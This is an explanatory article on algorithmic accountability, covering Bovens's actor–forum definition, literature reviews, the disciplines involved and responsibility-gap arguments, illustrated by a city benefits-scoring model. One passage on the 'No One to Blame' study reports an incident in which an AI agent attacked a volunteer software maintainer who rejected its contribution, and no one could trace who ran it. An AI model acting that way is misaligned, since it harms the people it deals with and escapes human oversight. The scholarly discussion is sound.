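# Algorithmic accountability: who answers for automated decisions, and how

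## Automated decisions and the field that studies who answers for them

Algorithmic accountability is the study of who must explain, justify and bear the consequences of decisions that software makes or shapes. These are decisions about people, such as whether a bank grants a loan, an employer reads an application or a public office keeps paying a benefit. An algorithm is a set of instructions for solving a problem, so nobody can fine it or call it to a hearing. The field therefore looks at the people and organisations around the software, and at the courts, auditors, regulators, newspapers and complaint procedures through which others can question them.

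Data & Society's *Algorithmic Accountability*, a primer that the research institute first prepared for a group of US members of Congress, defines the subject more narrowly, as assigning responsibility for harm when algorithmic decisions turn out discriminatory or inequitable. This definition leaves out other harms that someone must also answer for, such as when a system treats every group alike but stops the wrong people's payments.

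### How an automated decision comes about

An automated decision here means a decision about a person that software makes, or influences so strongly that its output usually determines the outcome. The definition includes the second kind because in many offices a person still signs the decision.

Suppose a city benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year, 8,000 from people born in the country and 2,000 from people born abroad. Some claims contain errors, such as a wrong income or a missing member of the household. The office buys a model from a private vendor that scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the risk that it contains an error. A score of 70 or more sends the claim to a caseworker, who may stop payment. The vendor is the system's developer, the office is its deployer, and a referral to the caseworker is a flag. Such arrangements also exist in practice. In *What to account for when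 accounting for algorithms*, Wieringa (2020) uses the example of a private company that builds a benefits-fraud model for a municipality to show how hard it can be to say who should answer.

The process begins with data, long before any claimant notices it. The vendor needs old claims that caseworkers have already marked as correct or wrong. Those caseworkers had their own habits about which files to open and what to count as an error. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a scholar of computational journalism, points out in Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014) that such labelling can carry human bias into the finished system.

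The vendor's engineers use these records to build the model, a formula that links features of a claim, such as reported income or recent changes of address, to the chance of an error. They choose the features and the method, and decide when the model is good enough to sell. Once the office installs the model, the software scores each new claim as it arrives. Office staff still enter the data, so a clerk who mistypes an income changes the score.

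A score leads to a decision only once someone sets a threshold. If the threshold is 70, a claim that scores 71 goes to a caseworker and one that scores 69 goes straight to payment. Lowering the threshold to 60 would also flag the claims that score between 60 and 69. The caseworkers could then catch more wrong claims, but they would also trouble more people whose claims were correct. Diakopoulos calls the balance between missing wrong claims and flagging correct ones a value judgement, since it favours some people over others. It is often unclear who makes that judgement. The vendor may set 70 as the default, or a manager may choose it because it flags about as many claims as the caseworkers can read in a week. Wieringa notes that specifications often omit the balance of errors, so developers have to notice the ethical question themselves before they can raise it with anyone.

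In the last step, the caseworker reads the flagged claim and either approves or stops the payment. Engineers call this having a human in the loop, because nothing happens without a person's consent. With a human "on the loop", the software would stop payments by itself unless someone intervened, and with the human "out of the loop", nobody would be watching. A human in the loop may have less control than the term suggests. Diakopoulos observes that even when a person makes the final decision, the algorithm steers that person towards some of the information or towards a recommended answer. A caseworker who sees only files already marked as probably wrong may rarely disagree, and if so, the flag in practice determines the outcome.

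Wieringa sorts the people who act on a system into decision makers, developers and users. In the benefits office, these are the manager who signs the contract, the vendor's engineers and the caseworkers. The claimant is affected by the result but belongs to none of the three groups.

### From a warning in 1996 to a yearly conference

Concern about who answers for automated decisions is older than machine learning. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability was eroding in computerised societies and named four barriers to accountability, including the habit of blaming the computer. Wieringa finds the same theme in other old traditions, including "literate programming", the practice of writing programs so that people can read them.

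Journalists did much to spread the phrase "algorithmic accountability" in the 2010s. In a 2014 report for Columbia Journalism Review, Diakopoulos divided what algorithms do into four basic operations: ranking, classifying, associating and filtering. He did not treat the results as inherently bad. When New York City began to rank buildings for fire-code inspections, the share of inspections that ended in an order to leave an unsafe dwelling rose from 13 to 70 percent. The city also scored about 15 percent of its teachers on how much they had supposedly added to their pupils' learning. News organisations obtained the scores through a freedom-of-information request, and analysis showed a correlation of only 24 percent between a teacher's scores for different classes or pupils, which made the scores too unstable to be a good measure of the teacher.

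Such requests often fail because companies guard their systems as trade secrets, and US law lets federal agencies withhold those secrets even when the software runs inside government. Diakopoulos therefore proposed that reporters work from the outside. The Tow Center's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* summarises how they study a system's inputs and outputs and infer how one leads to the other. The best-known work of this kind began in May 2016 with ProPublica's "Machine Bias" series. Diakopoulos's *The Algorithms Beat* describes how the news organisation charged that COMPAS, a score used in US criminal justice to predict reoffending, was biased by race.

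Computer scientists were meanwhile meeting at a workshop series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, FAT/ML for short. Its best-remembered text has thirteen authors, from universities and from Google and Microsoft. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, start from the premise that people design algorithms and the data behind them, so that some human is always ultimately responsible. "The algorithm did it", they write, is no acceptable excuse. Five principles follow:

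- **Responsibility:** people whom a system harms have a visible way to seek redress, and a named person inside the organisation must put things right in good time.
- **Explainability:** the organisation can explain decisions, and the data behind them, in non-technical terms.
- **Accuracy:** developers identify and record sources of error, so that they can plan for the worst case.
- **Auditability:** interested outsiders can probe and review how the system behaves.
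- **Fairness:** decisions do not have discriminatory or unjust effects across groups.

Developers would explain in a social impact statement how they meet these principles. They would revisit it at the design stage, before launch and after launch, and publish it when the system goes live. For the benefits office, the statement would name the person who answers for the model, tell claimants how to complain, and give separate error rates for people born in the country and people born abroad. Several terms in the principles are deliberately vague so that they can apply in many settings, and privacy is left out because it is well covered elsewhere.

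The text's weak point is enforcement, because it addresses developers and product managers but gives nobody the power to penalise a vendor who ignores it. It also asserts that a responsible human always exists, which philosophers dispute.

The community gained a full conference in 2018, now called the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAccT. Its call for papers reflects the subject's move beyond engineering by inviting legal, philosophical and sociological work alongside algorithmic and statistical research. For the ninth meeting, in Montréal in June 2026, FAccT (2026) reported a record 985 full submissions, up 21.3 percent from 812. Many of those papers concern fairness or transparency, so the figure overstates the amount of work on accountability itself.

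### What reviews of the literature found

By the late 2010s the writing on the subject was scattered across many disciplines, and Maranke Wieringa of Utrecht University set out to map it. A search for the phrase "algorithmic accountability" would have missed most of it, because much of the relevant work uses other words. Wieringa (2019) describes a solution in *Doing a systematic review/meta analysis on fuzzy phenomena*. Wieringa took 27 articles already known to be relevant, listed the keywords their authors had chosen and charted which keywords occurred together. The most strongly linked pairs became a trial query, which returned 2,076 English titles in Web of Science, a database of academic publications. Wieringa judged 114 of these clearly relevant and used their keywords to build the final query.

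For the published review, Wieringa ran the final query in the databases Web of Science and Scopus on 8 November 2018 and screened the titles by hand, 5,618 from one and 16,188 from the other. This left 242 English articles from 2008 to 2018. Wieringa then grouped and ranked them to identify 93 "core articles", and based the analysis on those.

The method does fairly well on its own test. The query could find 24 of the original 27 articles, although the databases had not yet indexed four of those on the day of the search. One weakness is that legal articles have author keywords less often, so law had less influence on the wording of the query. Another is that well over nine in ten of the titles returned were irrelevant, so the selection depends heavily on Wieringa's own judgement of relevance.

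Wieringa organized the literature using a definition of accountability by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Wieringa found that many authors called for new supervisory bodies, but few said what such a body should look like. Work on explainable AI focused on how a system reaches its output and mostly ignored why anyone had thought the system desirable or good enough to use. On consequences, Wieringa warned of "virtue-washing", in which companies adopt ethical codes that no outsider can enforce.

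Wieringa concludes that writers on algorithms seldom drew on the theory of accountability that governance scholars had already worked out, and that no discipline could deal with the matter alone. To address the first problem, Wieringa defines accountability as a "networked" account in which several actors answer to several forums, for part or all of the system, at every stage of its life. In the benefits office, the vendor would justify its tests to the manager before the sale, the manager would tell the city council why the office needed a model at all, and the caseworker would give a claimant reasons for a stopped payment. On this view, too much detail can also overwhelm a forum. This work describes what scholars had written and does not measure whether any of these arrangements makes vendors or officials behave better.

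Later reviews shifted the emphasis. For *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability*, Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024) searched five databases in July 2023, narrowed 880 results to 67 articles and coded them passage by passage. They added the trigger, the event that starts an accountability process, such as an error, a harm or a breach of law. They also found proposals to hold the algorithm itself to account, which current law does not allow because software has no legal personality. They counted 182 passages, in 51 of the articles, about who should answer, but only 55 about the forum and 38 about sanctions. These counts depend on how finely the coders divided the text, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that scholars have spent far more effort on who should answer than on who would judge them and what sanctions would follow.

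In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions leave nobody who could answer for a decision, however hard anyone tries. This breaks sharply with most earlier research, which they say treats failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards, audits or institutions could remove. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and other specialists, and turned their findings into 20 diagnostic questions. They applied these to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision), and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In the incident they examined, an agent had attacked a volunteer software maintainer who rejected its contribution, and nobody could identify the person running the agent.

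The authors qualify this claim, granting that accountability may become possible once the arrangement itself changes. Their literature search also looked for variants of the word "unaccountable", so it collected papers already concerned with failure and cannot show how common such cases are. Other recent reviews narrow the field by technology. *LAAF* (2026), for instance, covers only applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and examines how authors define accountability, what mechanisms they propose and how these fit regulation.

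### What each discipline asks

Philosophers ask who is to blame, and whether handing a decision to a computer can itself be negligent. They try to keep blame separate from the question of who pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to compensate or be punished for harm. It counts Nissenbaum among those who focus on answerability instead. The vendor's engineers might deserve blame for careless testing even if a contract shifts every cost to the city.

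Lawyers ask who must pay, who must explain and what a court can order disclosed. Their answers do not always depend on the state. Written when US legislators had shown little interest, Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* turned to company codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers, partly because trade secrecy kept the people affected from examining the software.

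Computer scientists want something they can measure or prove. The 2024 review by Nguyen and colleagues cites machine-readable records of who built a system and for what use, and toolkits that automate much of an audit. Researchers in information systems study the people who are held accountable. In one experiment cited in the review, people pressed to account for themselves took longer to decide, and did worse at tasks when their AI partner outperformed them.

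Scholars of public administration study who oversees officials and how much discretion those officials still have. Wieringa borrows the field's distinction between street-level bureaucrats, who meet citizens and have wide room for judgement, screen-level bureaucrats, whose software narrows that room, and systems that replace officials altogether. The caseworker in the benefits office is a screen-level bureaucrat. Elected politicians can call a civil servant to account because they delegated the task, but the chain of delegation becomes harder to follow once the civil servant has in turn delegated to a vendor's model.

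The term "accountability" covers so many questions that its meaning has become unclear. Nguyen and colleagues cite a review by Kempton and colleagues in which almost half the papers used the term without defining it.

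## What accountability means

Writers on algorithms who do define accountability often borrow a definition from a debate about the European Union. Critics had long complained that EU bodies answered to too few people. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted a test that would show whether an official or agency answered to anyone. He thought the word itself was little help because it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

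### The definition, part by part

His definition, which Wieringa later borrowed, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. If the head of the benefits office has to report to the city council on the model that flags claims, the head is the actor and the council is the forum.

An actor can be a person or an organisation. A forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Some forums gave the actor its powers, as the council did when it entrusted benefits to the office. A court can demand an explanation from the office even though it delegated nothing to it.

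The duty to explain may come from a law, informal pressure or the actor's own promise, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit. The actor must feel bound by this duty and direct the explanation at a particular forum, so a leaflet that praises a new model to the general public does not count as accountability.

The actor then gives its account in three stages. First, the head of the office informs the council, for example by reporting how many correct claims the model flagged and why the threshold is 70. Councillors then ask questions, such as whether that threshold suits the claimants or only the caseworkers' timetable. Finally, they pass judgement by approving the report or condemning the policy.

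Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require that a sanction be possible, even if the forum never imposes one, because an actor who risks nothing is merely supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because it includes the work of ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints against public bodies and often obtain redress without any power to punish. The word also covers rewards. Bad publicity can be a sufficient consequence. Sometimes another body brings the consequences about. For example, an auditor exposes waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency.

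A relationship either meets these conditions or does not. Bovens offers three separate criteria for judging how well it works: whether elected bodies gain control over officials, whether officials find it harder to abuse their power, and whether the organisation learns. These criteria can conflict. If the council punishes every slip, the office may focus so much on following rules that it stops looking for better ways to check claims.

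### Several actors, several forums

A public office usually faces more than one forum, which Bovens calls the problem of "many eyes". The benefits office may have to answer to politicians, courts, auditors, professional bodies and claimants' groups, each applying its own criteria. The council might praise the office for saving money while a court finds that it had no legal power to use the data.

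Wieringa's "networked" account allows for this plurality. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models* (Poechhacker and Kacianka, 2021) quotes the full definition, which includes forums inside or outside the organisation, formal or informal. The definition also distinguishes a "modular" account, which covers one aspect of the system, from an "integral" account, which covers all of it.

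The distinction between modular and integral accounts matters in practice. Suppose the vendor shows that its model predicts errors as accurately as the contract requires, the manager shows that a threshold of 70 produces a workload the staff can handle, and the caseworker shows that each stopped payment followed the rules. All three have given acceptable accounts of their parts, but nobody has explained why the city should score its claimants at all.

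Wieringa also extends accountability back to the design and purchase of a system, whereas Bovens regards it as retrospective. The difference is smaller than it looks, because when the manager questions the vendor's tests before signing the contract, the questions concern work the vendor has already done and can justify. If the office instead invites claimants to comment on a plan, Bovens would call that participation, because nobody yet has to justify anything or submit to judgement.

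O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) find the forum too narrow a picture of accountability and add two other spaces in which people answer to one another: the "agora", which they regard as more basic, and the "bazaar", which grows out of everyday exchanges. A caseworker and a claimant who sort out a mistake across the counter might fit the bazaar better than the forum.

### Responsibility, liability, transparency and answerability

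Responsibility connects a person or organisation to an outcome through cause, role or fault. Accountability adds somebody who can demand an explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether an actor can have one without the other. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) describes a view on which someone can be responsible for something without being accountable for it, but not the reverse. For example, someone who commits a crime after long psychological abuse may be responsible for it, yet it may be unfair to blame them fully. Nissenbaum allows that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did. On her view, the head of the benefits office can owe the council an explanation for a clerk's typing mistake without being at fault.

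Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom Lechterman cites, go further and call software itself accountable, since people can sanction it by changing or deleting it. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson, 2022) argues instead that the accountable actors have to be the people and organisations that design and use software, because software has no beliefs or obligations and cannot respond to interrogation. The definition from public administration supports Johnson's view, because a city can delete a faulty model without anyone having explained it.

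Liability means that someone faces a consequence, such as paying compensation or being punished, with or without an explanation. *LAAF*, which reviews 122 studies, describes liability without accountability as "punishment without proof". The phrase fits a payment that ends the matter before anyone has asked what happened, but it is too strong for an ordinary lawsuit, in which a court weighs evidence.

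Transparency means that relevant information is available. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, describe it as information that an organisation "pushes" out, so that people need not go looking for it. A forum needs such information, but Bovens points out that publishing it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. Control also differs from accountability, since the council can order the office to switch the model off without anyone having to justify anything.

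Answerability can mean either one part of accountability or the whole relationship. Bovens links it to the stage at which the forum questions the actor. The political scientist Andreas Schedler, whom Johnson cites, similarly divides accountability into answerability and enforcement. *LAAF* and others use the broader sense. That review also notes that an organisation cannot explain or correct an error it has no means of detecting. If the benefits office never rechecks the claims on which it stopped payment, it cannot tell the council how many of them were correct.

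### Virtue and mechanism

"Accountable" can describe a quality, such as openness or a willingness to listen, as when people call an official "very accountable". It can also describe an arrangement in which the official answers to someone else, such as a council. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls the quality a virtue and the arrangement a mechanism, and blames much of the confusion in the literature on mixing them up.

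Accountability as a virtue is popular in politics because it commits nobody to much. A survey that Bovens cites found "accountability" in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, and most of those bills hardly used the word again. Researchers can still measure the virtue if they first choose standards. The charity One World Trust, for example, assessed 30 large global organisations a year on transparency, participation, evaluation and the handling of complaints. But good conduct means different things for different kinds of organisation, and Bovens doubts that one standard could suit them all.

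Researchers who study accountability as a virtue look for bad behaviour, such as an office hiding its error rates, while those who study it as a mechanism look for gaps in supervision, such as an auditor who cannot demand documents. An organisation can do well on one and badly on the other. The benefits office might publish its false flag rate every month and apologise for each mistake, although nobody could compel it to do either. A secretive office might face an auditor who has all the necessary powers. Even a strong mechanism may not improve behaviour. Bovens reports a concern about an "accountability trap", in which officials under constant scrutiny get better at satisfying the forum without serving the public any better.

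### Who, for what, to whom, under which circumstances

The 2007 definition describes a relationship without settling who ought to be in it when a new system does harm. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, draw four questions from it that any such arrangement has to settle. For the benefits office they might work out as follows:

- **Who is accountable?** Candidates include the vendor's engineers, the manager who set the threshold and the head of the office. Some actors may have done nothing wrong, but have the money to compensate people, the knowledge to explain the system or the senior position.
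- **For what?** The obvious harm is a wrongly stopped payment. The answer can also cover harms that the law does not yet recognise, such as some losses of privacy.
- **To whom?** The forum can include the claimants, the lawyers and advocacy groups who speak for them, and outsiders with an oversight role, such as journalists and councillors.
- **Under which circumstances?** This settles what the actor owes the forum, for instance a written reason on request or answers at a public hearing.

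The questions can have many answers, and Cooper and colleagues use moral philosophy to narrow them down. Nissenbaum's 1996 work had relied on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that people deserve blame when they cause a harm through faulty action. Cooper and colleagues apply this idea to the relationship between actor and forum. People who are to blame for a harm almost always belong among the actors, and those who suffered from the blameworthy action almost always belong in the forum.

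Suppose the manager chose a cutoff of 70 to match the staff's workload and never checked how many correct claims it would flag. A claimant with a correct claim then loses a month's payment. The manager carelessly helped to cause that loss, so he owes an account of his decision, and the claimant may demand one even if the office's rules mention only the council. Blame therefore entitles affected people to an account even when the organisation's formal structure may not. But an actor may also have to answer for a decision without being to blame for it.

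Knowing who is to blame does not always settle who is owed an account. If the model flags correct claims from people born abroad more often than other correct claims, all 2,000 of those claimants have run a higher risk, but the office has stopped payment to only some of them. Cooper and colleagues consider it hard to determine whether an actor in this position owes an account to the whole group or only to the individuals it harmed.

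### From delegation to correction

An accountability relationship can be formally established but stall in practice. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a seven-step process. People delegate a task to an AI system, a forum requests an explanation, the actor responds, and the two discuss the response. The forum then judges and may impose a sanction, and the people in charge update the system.

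Kun's historical model is Magna Carta, the charter English barons won from their king in 1215. It set up a forum of 25 elected barons, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, with armed force as the sanction. For modern AI, he draws the steps as a Markov chain, a diagram in which each state leads to others with some probability. This suits a process that can return to an earlier step, as when a council finds the vendor's answers incomplete and reopens the discussion or asks for more data.

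Most descriptions of accountability end with the sanction. Kun adds the update because he thinks that accountability exists to protect people from future harm and that rewards and punishments are only tools for doing so. If the council fines the vendor but the model keeps making the same errors, next year's claimants are no better off.

Kun also insists that accountability requires a sanction, yet his diagram allows an update to follow directly from a request or a discussion. The 2007 definition resolves this tension because it requires only that consequences be possible. If the office corrects the model as soon as the council asks about it, the council imposes no penalty, but it could have done so.

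### Where theorists disagree

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) compares several definitions of accountability and finds that they broadly agree on its parts: someone who answers, the area they answer for, someone who calls them to account, an obligation, a process, and powers to impose sanctions, demand changes or provide redress. The remaining differences can still determine who has to answer. Poechhacker and Kacianka note that after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, either the company or the safety driver could be considered accountable, depending on the definition.

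Lechterman thinks people often talk past each other about accountability because they have different relationships in mind. "Forensic" accountability concerns who, after a harm, should answer for it to anyone with a moral or legal complaint. "Agent" accountability holds between someone who delegates a task and the person who carries it out. He takes both terms from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who complained in *Accountability* (2014) that people too often reduce the idea to elections or to catching officials out. Lechterman illustrates the confusion with the World Bank, which answers well to the governments that authorise it and poorly to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders and critics disagree about whether it is accountable, and each side is right in its own sense. The benefits office would be in the same position if it satisfied the council and ignored its claimants.

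Lechterman also argues that accountability is limited because the idea itself does not supply the standards a forum needs to judge an actor. For example, the office can report separate false flag rates for people born in the country and people born abroad, but the council cannot judge the figures until someone decides how large a gap is acceptable. He still sees value in demanding accounts before such standards exist, since accounts can expose gross wrongdoing and help people work out what the standards should be.

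Johnson treats accountability as a social practice that depends on shared beliefs about who owes an explanation, for what, and what counts as a good one. When a bridge collapses, investigators can compare the beams, the installation and the design calculations with established engineering norms. In 2022 she found no comparable norms for choosing data or deciding when a model is accurate enough, so she described algorithmic accountability as still "in the making".

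The definition Johnson starts from requires both actor and forum to believe that the actor owes an explanation, so an actor could escape accountability by denying that it owes one. Johnson replies that such a refusal may be a sign of a practice that is still forming. Each public demand and each grudging reply strengthens the belief that an explanation is due. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) likewise describes affected people who claim the standing of a forum, while institutions may comply, negotiate, deflect or refuse.

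Legislators and standards bodies have since supplied some of the missing norms. *LAAF* compares the research with 12 regulatory and standards documents, whose existence weakens the claim that norms are missing. But her diagnosis still holds on two points. *LAAF* finds no shared measures of accountability, and it finds that writers call for human oversight without saying who should review a decision, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule it.

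Williams and colleagues instead identify answerability, the need to give an account, as what the many definitions of accountability have in common. They argue that principles such as transparency and explainability remain aspirations until someone can call an organisation to account for ignoring them. This view emphasises the forum's demand for an account and leaves open how severe the consequences must be.

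### Four hard cases

Suppose the vendor posts the model's code online, but nobody has a right to question the company about it. By the 2007 definition, this is only transparency, because there is no forum and the vendor has no duty to explain. Readers may not even agree on what the code does. Lechterman notes that prominent computer scientists disagreed about this when Reddit released the code of its content moderation system. Johnson would add that a practice of accountability might still develop if reporters started to ask questions about the code and the vendor felt obliged to reply.

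In another city, the office pays a fine for wrongly stopping payments but doesn't explain how the mistakes happened. Whether it was accountable depends on whether anyone was entitled to an explanation. If the office had a duty to explain and refused, it was accountable but defied that duty. If it could settle the matter by paying the fine, it was liable but not accountable. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg, whose definition Poechhacker and Kacianka reproduce, takes an unusually narrow view of sanctions. He counts a penalty as part of accountability only if it is for failing to inform or explain, so a fine for the office's silence would count, but a fine for stopping the payments would not.

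A third office explains every decision at length and answers the claimant's questions, but no appeal, supervisor or newspaper can do anything about the result. The office faces no possible consequences, and theorists disagree most sharply about this case. Bovens and Kun would deny that it is accountability, while scholars who consider reporting and debate sufficient would accept it. Williams and colleagues would probably reject it too, because they put answerability first only as a way to make other duties enforceable, and nothing is enforceable here. The case is also rarer than it sounds, because Bovens counts embarrassment and lost reputation as consequences. Almost any explanation given in public could therefore meet his test. That breadth lets him include ombudsmen and the press, but it also lets weak arrangements qualify.

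Finally, the vendor sets up an internal board to review its own model. Whether all the elements of accountability are present depends on who the actor is. They are present if the engineers have to justify their work to the board, and the board can discipline them or delay a release. Bovens accepts a superior as a forum, Wieringa allows internal forums, and Kun gives a manager's review of developers as an example. If the actor is the company as a whole, there is no separate forum, because the company is questioning and judging itself. Bovens treats independence as part of a mechanism's quality and asks whether the forum is "sufficiently independent from the actor", so a board that reports to the head of sales would be a poor forum even for the engineers. Companies may also have their own reasons for setting up such boards. Johnson observes that industries often adopt their own standards to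 fend off formal regulation.

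## Whether a machine's decision can leave no one responsible

Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues assumed that some human is always responsible for what an algorithm does. But Matthias (2004) had already argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines which keep learning while people use them will cause some harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

### The argument from control

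The argument has three steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
2. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. Such machines will therefore cause some harms for which no one is responsible.

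Ordinary products don't raise this problem, because the maker passes control to the user through the operating instructions. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

Matthias contrasts this with a lift in an office tower that adapts to traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting. The maker wrote a sound program, but the lift has since changed its own settings. Even a proof that the lift will eventually reach the shortest average waiting time does not rule out errors on the way, because it learns by making them.

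The benefits office could be in the same position. Suppose the vendor lets the model keep adjusting itself to the caseworkers' decisions, and it starts to flag people who recently changed address. A claimant with a correct claim loses a month's payment because of a rule that the engineers never wrote and the manager never saw. The argument that no one is responsible is weaker if the model stays fixed after installation. Engineers may still be unable to read what a neural network has stored, but the office can at least test it on old claims before relying on it.

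Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for a loss. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines would make such cases common. Society must either refuse to use them, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

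### Responsibility without fault

Control is a plausible condition for blame, but people can be responsible in other ways. Cooper and colleagues allow that someone may have to give an account simply because they hold a senior position. The law also recognises responsibility without fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some forms of liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so his conclusion is broader than his argument supports.

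His defenders can reply that paying for a harm is not the same as having done wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, warn that schemes which compensate victims regardless of fault may draw attention away from preventing harm, and that a rich company can absorb the cost. This is a good reason to want more than compensation, but it doesn't show that no one is responsible in any sense, because the office still owes the claimant an explanation and the missing money.

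*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers a more unusual remedy, in which certain people take responsibility for a harm just by declaring that they do. A declaration by the head of the office could plausibly create a duty to explain the harm and repair it, but it is harder to see how it could make someone blameworthy for an event they could not have prevented.

### Foreseeing the kind of error

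In January the manager can know that the model will wrongly flag some claimants in June, though not which ones. If tests show that it flags one correct claim in twenty, the office should expect about 50 wrong flags for every 1,000 correct claims. Whoever approved the model either accepted that error rate or should have asked what it was.

Matthias anticipates this objection in a footnote. Even if 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, he writes, that does not rule out errors, so it does not help settle who is responsible. He is right that a statistic cannot identify who will suffer, but someone who takes a known risk with other people's income can be responsible for taking it, whoever turns out to lose. His own examples suggest this, because in both of them somebody made a choice about a type of error in advance. The designers of a lung cancer detection program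 made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. He also grants that a lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers.

The objection is weaker when the type of error is new. A model that keeps learning may develop a fault that no earlier test could have revealed. The office could still have foreseen that something unexpected might happen, but so could anyone who has used a learning system. If that were enough for blame, they would all be to blame for everything that went wrong.

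For such cases, some philosophers accept the gap but deny that it matters much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view by Simpson and Müller, who observe that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller argue that society tolerates this and could tolerate AI failures too, if developers reduced both the total risk and the risk to each person as far as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people dispute whether AI can have standards of care like those for bridges. They also distrust letting experts set their own risk threshold. Regulators have since written standards, which supports Simpson and Müller's argument, but these excuse an office only if it meets them.

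Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is also more optimistic than Matthias. According to Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Königs thinks autonomous robots do create gaps but that these need not be a problem. Champagne objects that a gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. He has a point if a gap means that someone *ought* to be responsible and no one is. But by that definition the lost Mars vehicle is not a gap, and the question becomes which harms call for a responsible person. The case for holding someone responsible is stronger for a stopped benefit than for a lost vehicle, because the city imposed the risk on people who could not refuse it.

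### Tracing a harm to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Philosophers call basing responsibility on an earlier choice in this way "tracing". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it from one person's earlier choices to those of everyone who designs, buys or operates an autonomous system.

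Tracing is half of their account of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over weapons that select their own targets. The other half, which they call tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people. Their example of a tracking failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had only learned to detect snow in the background. A benefits model would fail in the same way if it flagged claims for containing translated documents rather than errors.

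The tracing condition requires at least one person, in the design or the use of the system, who meets two tests:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- The person also understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly react to them because of those effects.

Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight that the cockpit systems will let him do his duty, and their designers should make this check possible. The manager at the benefits office should ask, before signing the contract, whether caseworkers will have the information and time to disagree with a flag.

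This answers much of Matthias's argument, because someone may have exercised the relevant control months before the harm. It does not show that a responsible person always exists, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where none does. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will make the decisions about its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. No one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so there is "arguably a responsibility gap".

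The benefits office would have the same problem if the vendor's engineers knew that the model handled foreign income records badly but thought this was the city's concern, while the manager accepted responsibility for a model he believed was reliable. Yet few people would say that nobody was at fault, since the engineers could have warned the manager and he could have asked. People are often blamed for careless ignorance, so a gap in responsibility remains only where the ignorance was reasonable.

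Decisions are harder to trace to a person when they come from systems made of many AI agents. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that there may be no traceable causal connection between such a system's decision and any particular human. Sometimes the connection exists but nobody recorded it. *AUDITA* (2026) builds on proposals to give agents identifiers, log their activity and record what authority a human has delegated to them. Such a log may link a decision to a person, but it cannot show that this person could have understood the risk.

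### Four gaps instead of one

Much of this dispute arises because "responsible" has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separate four, each with its own gap.

| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | A wrongly stopped payment that nobody could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | A caseworker who cannot say why she followed the flag |
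| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | A head of office who cannot answer the council because the vendor keeps the method secret |
| Active responsibility | People who see, and act on, their duty to prevent harm | Engineers who think only about the model's accuracy |

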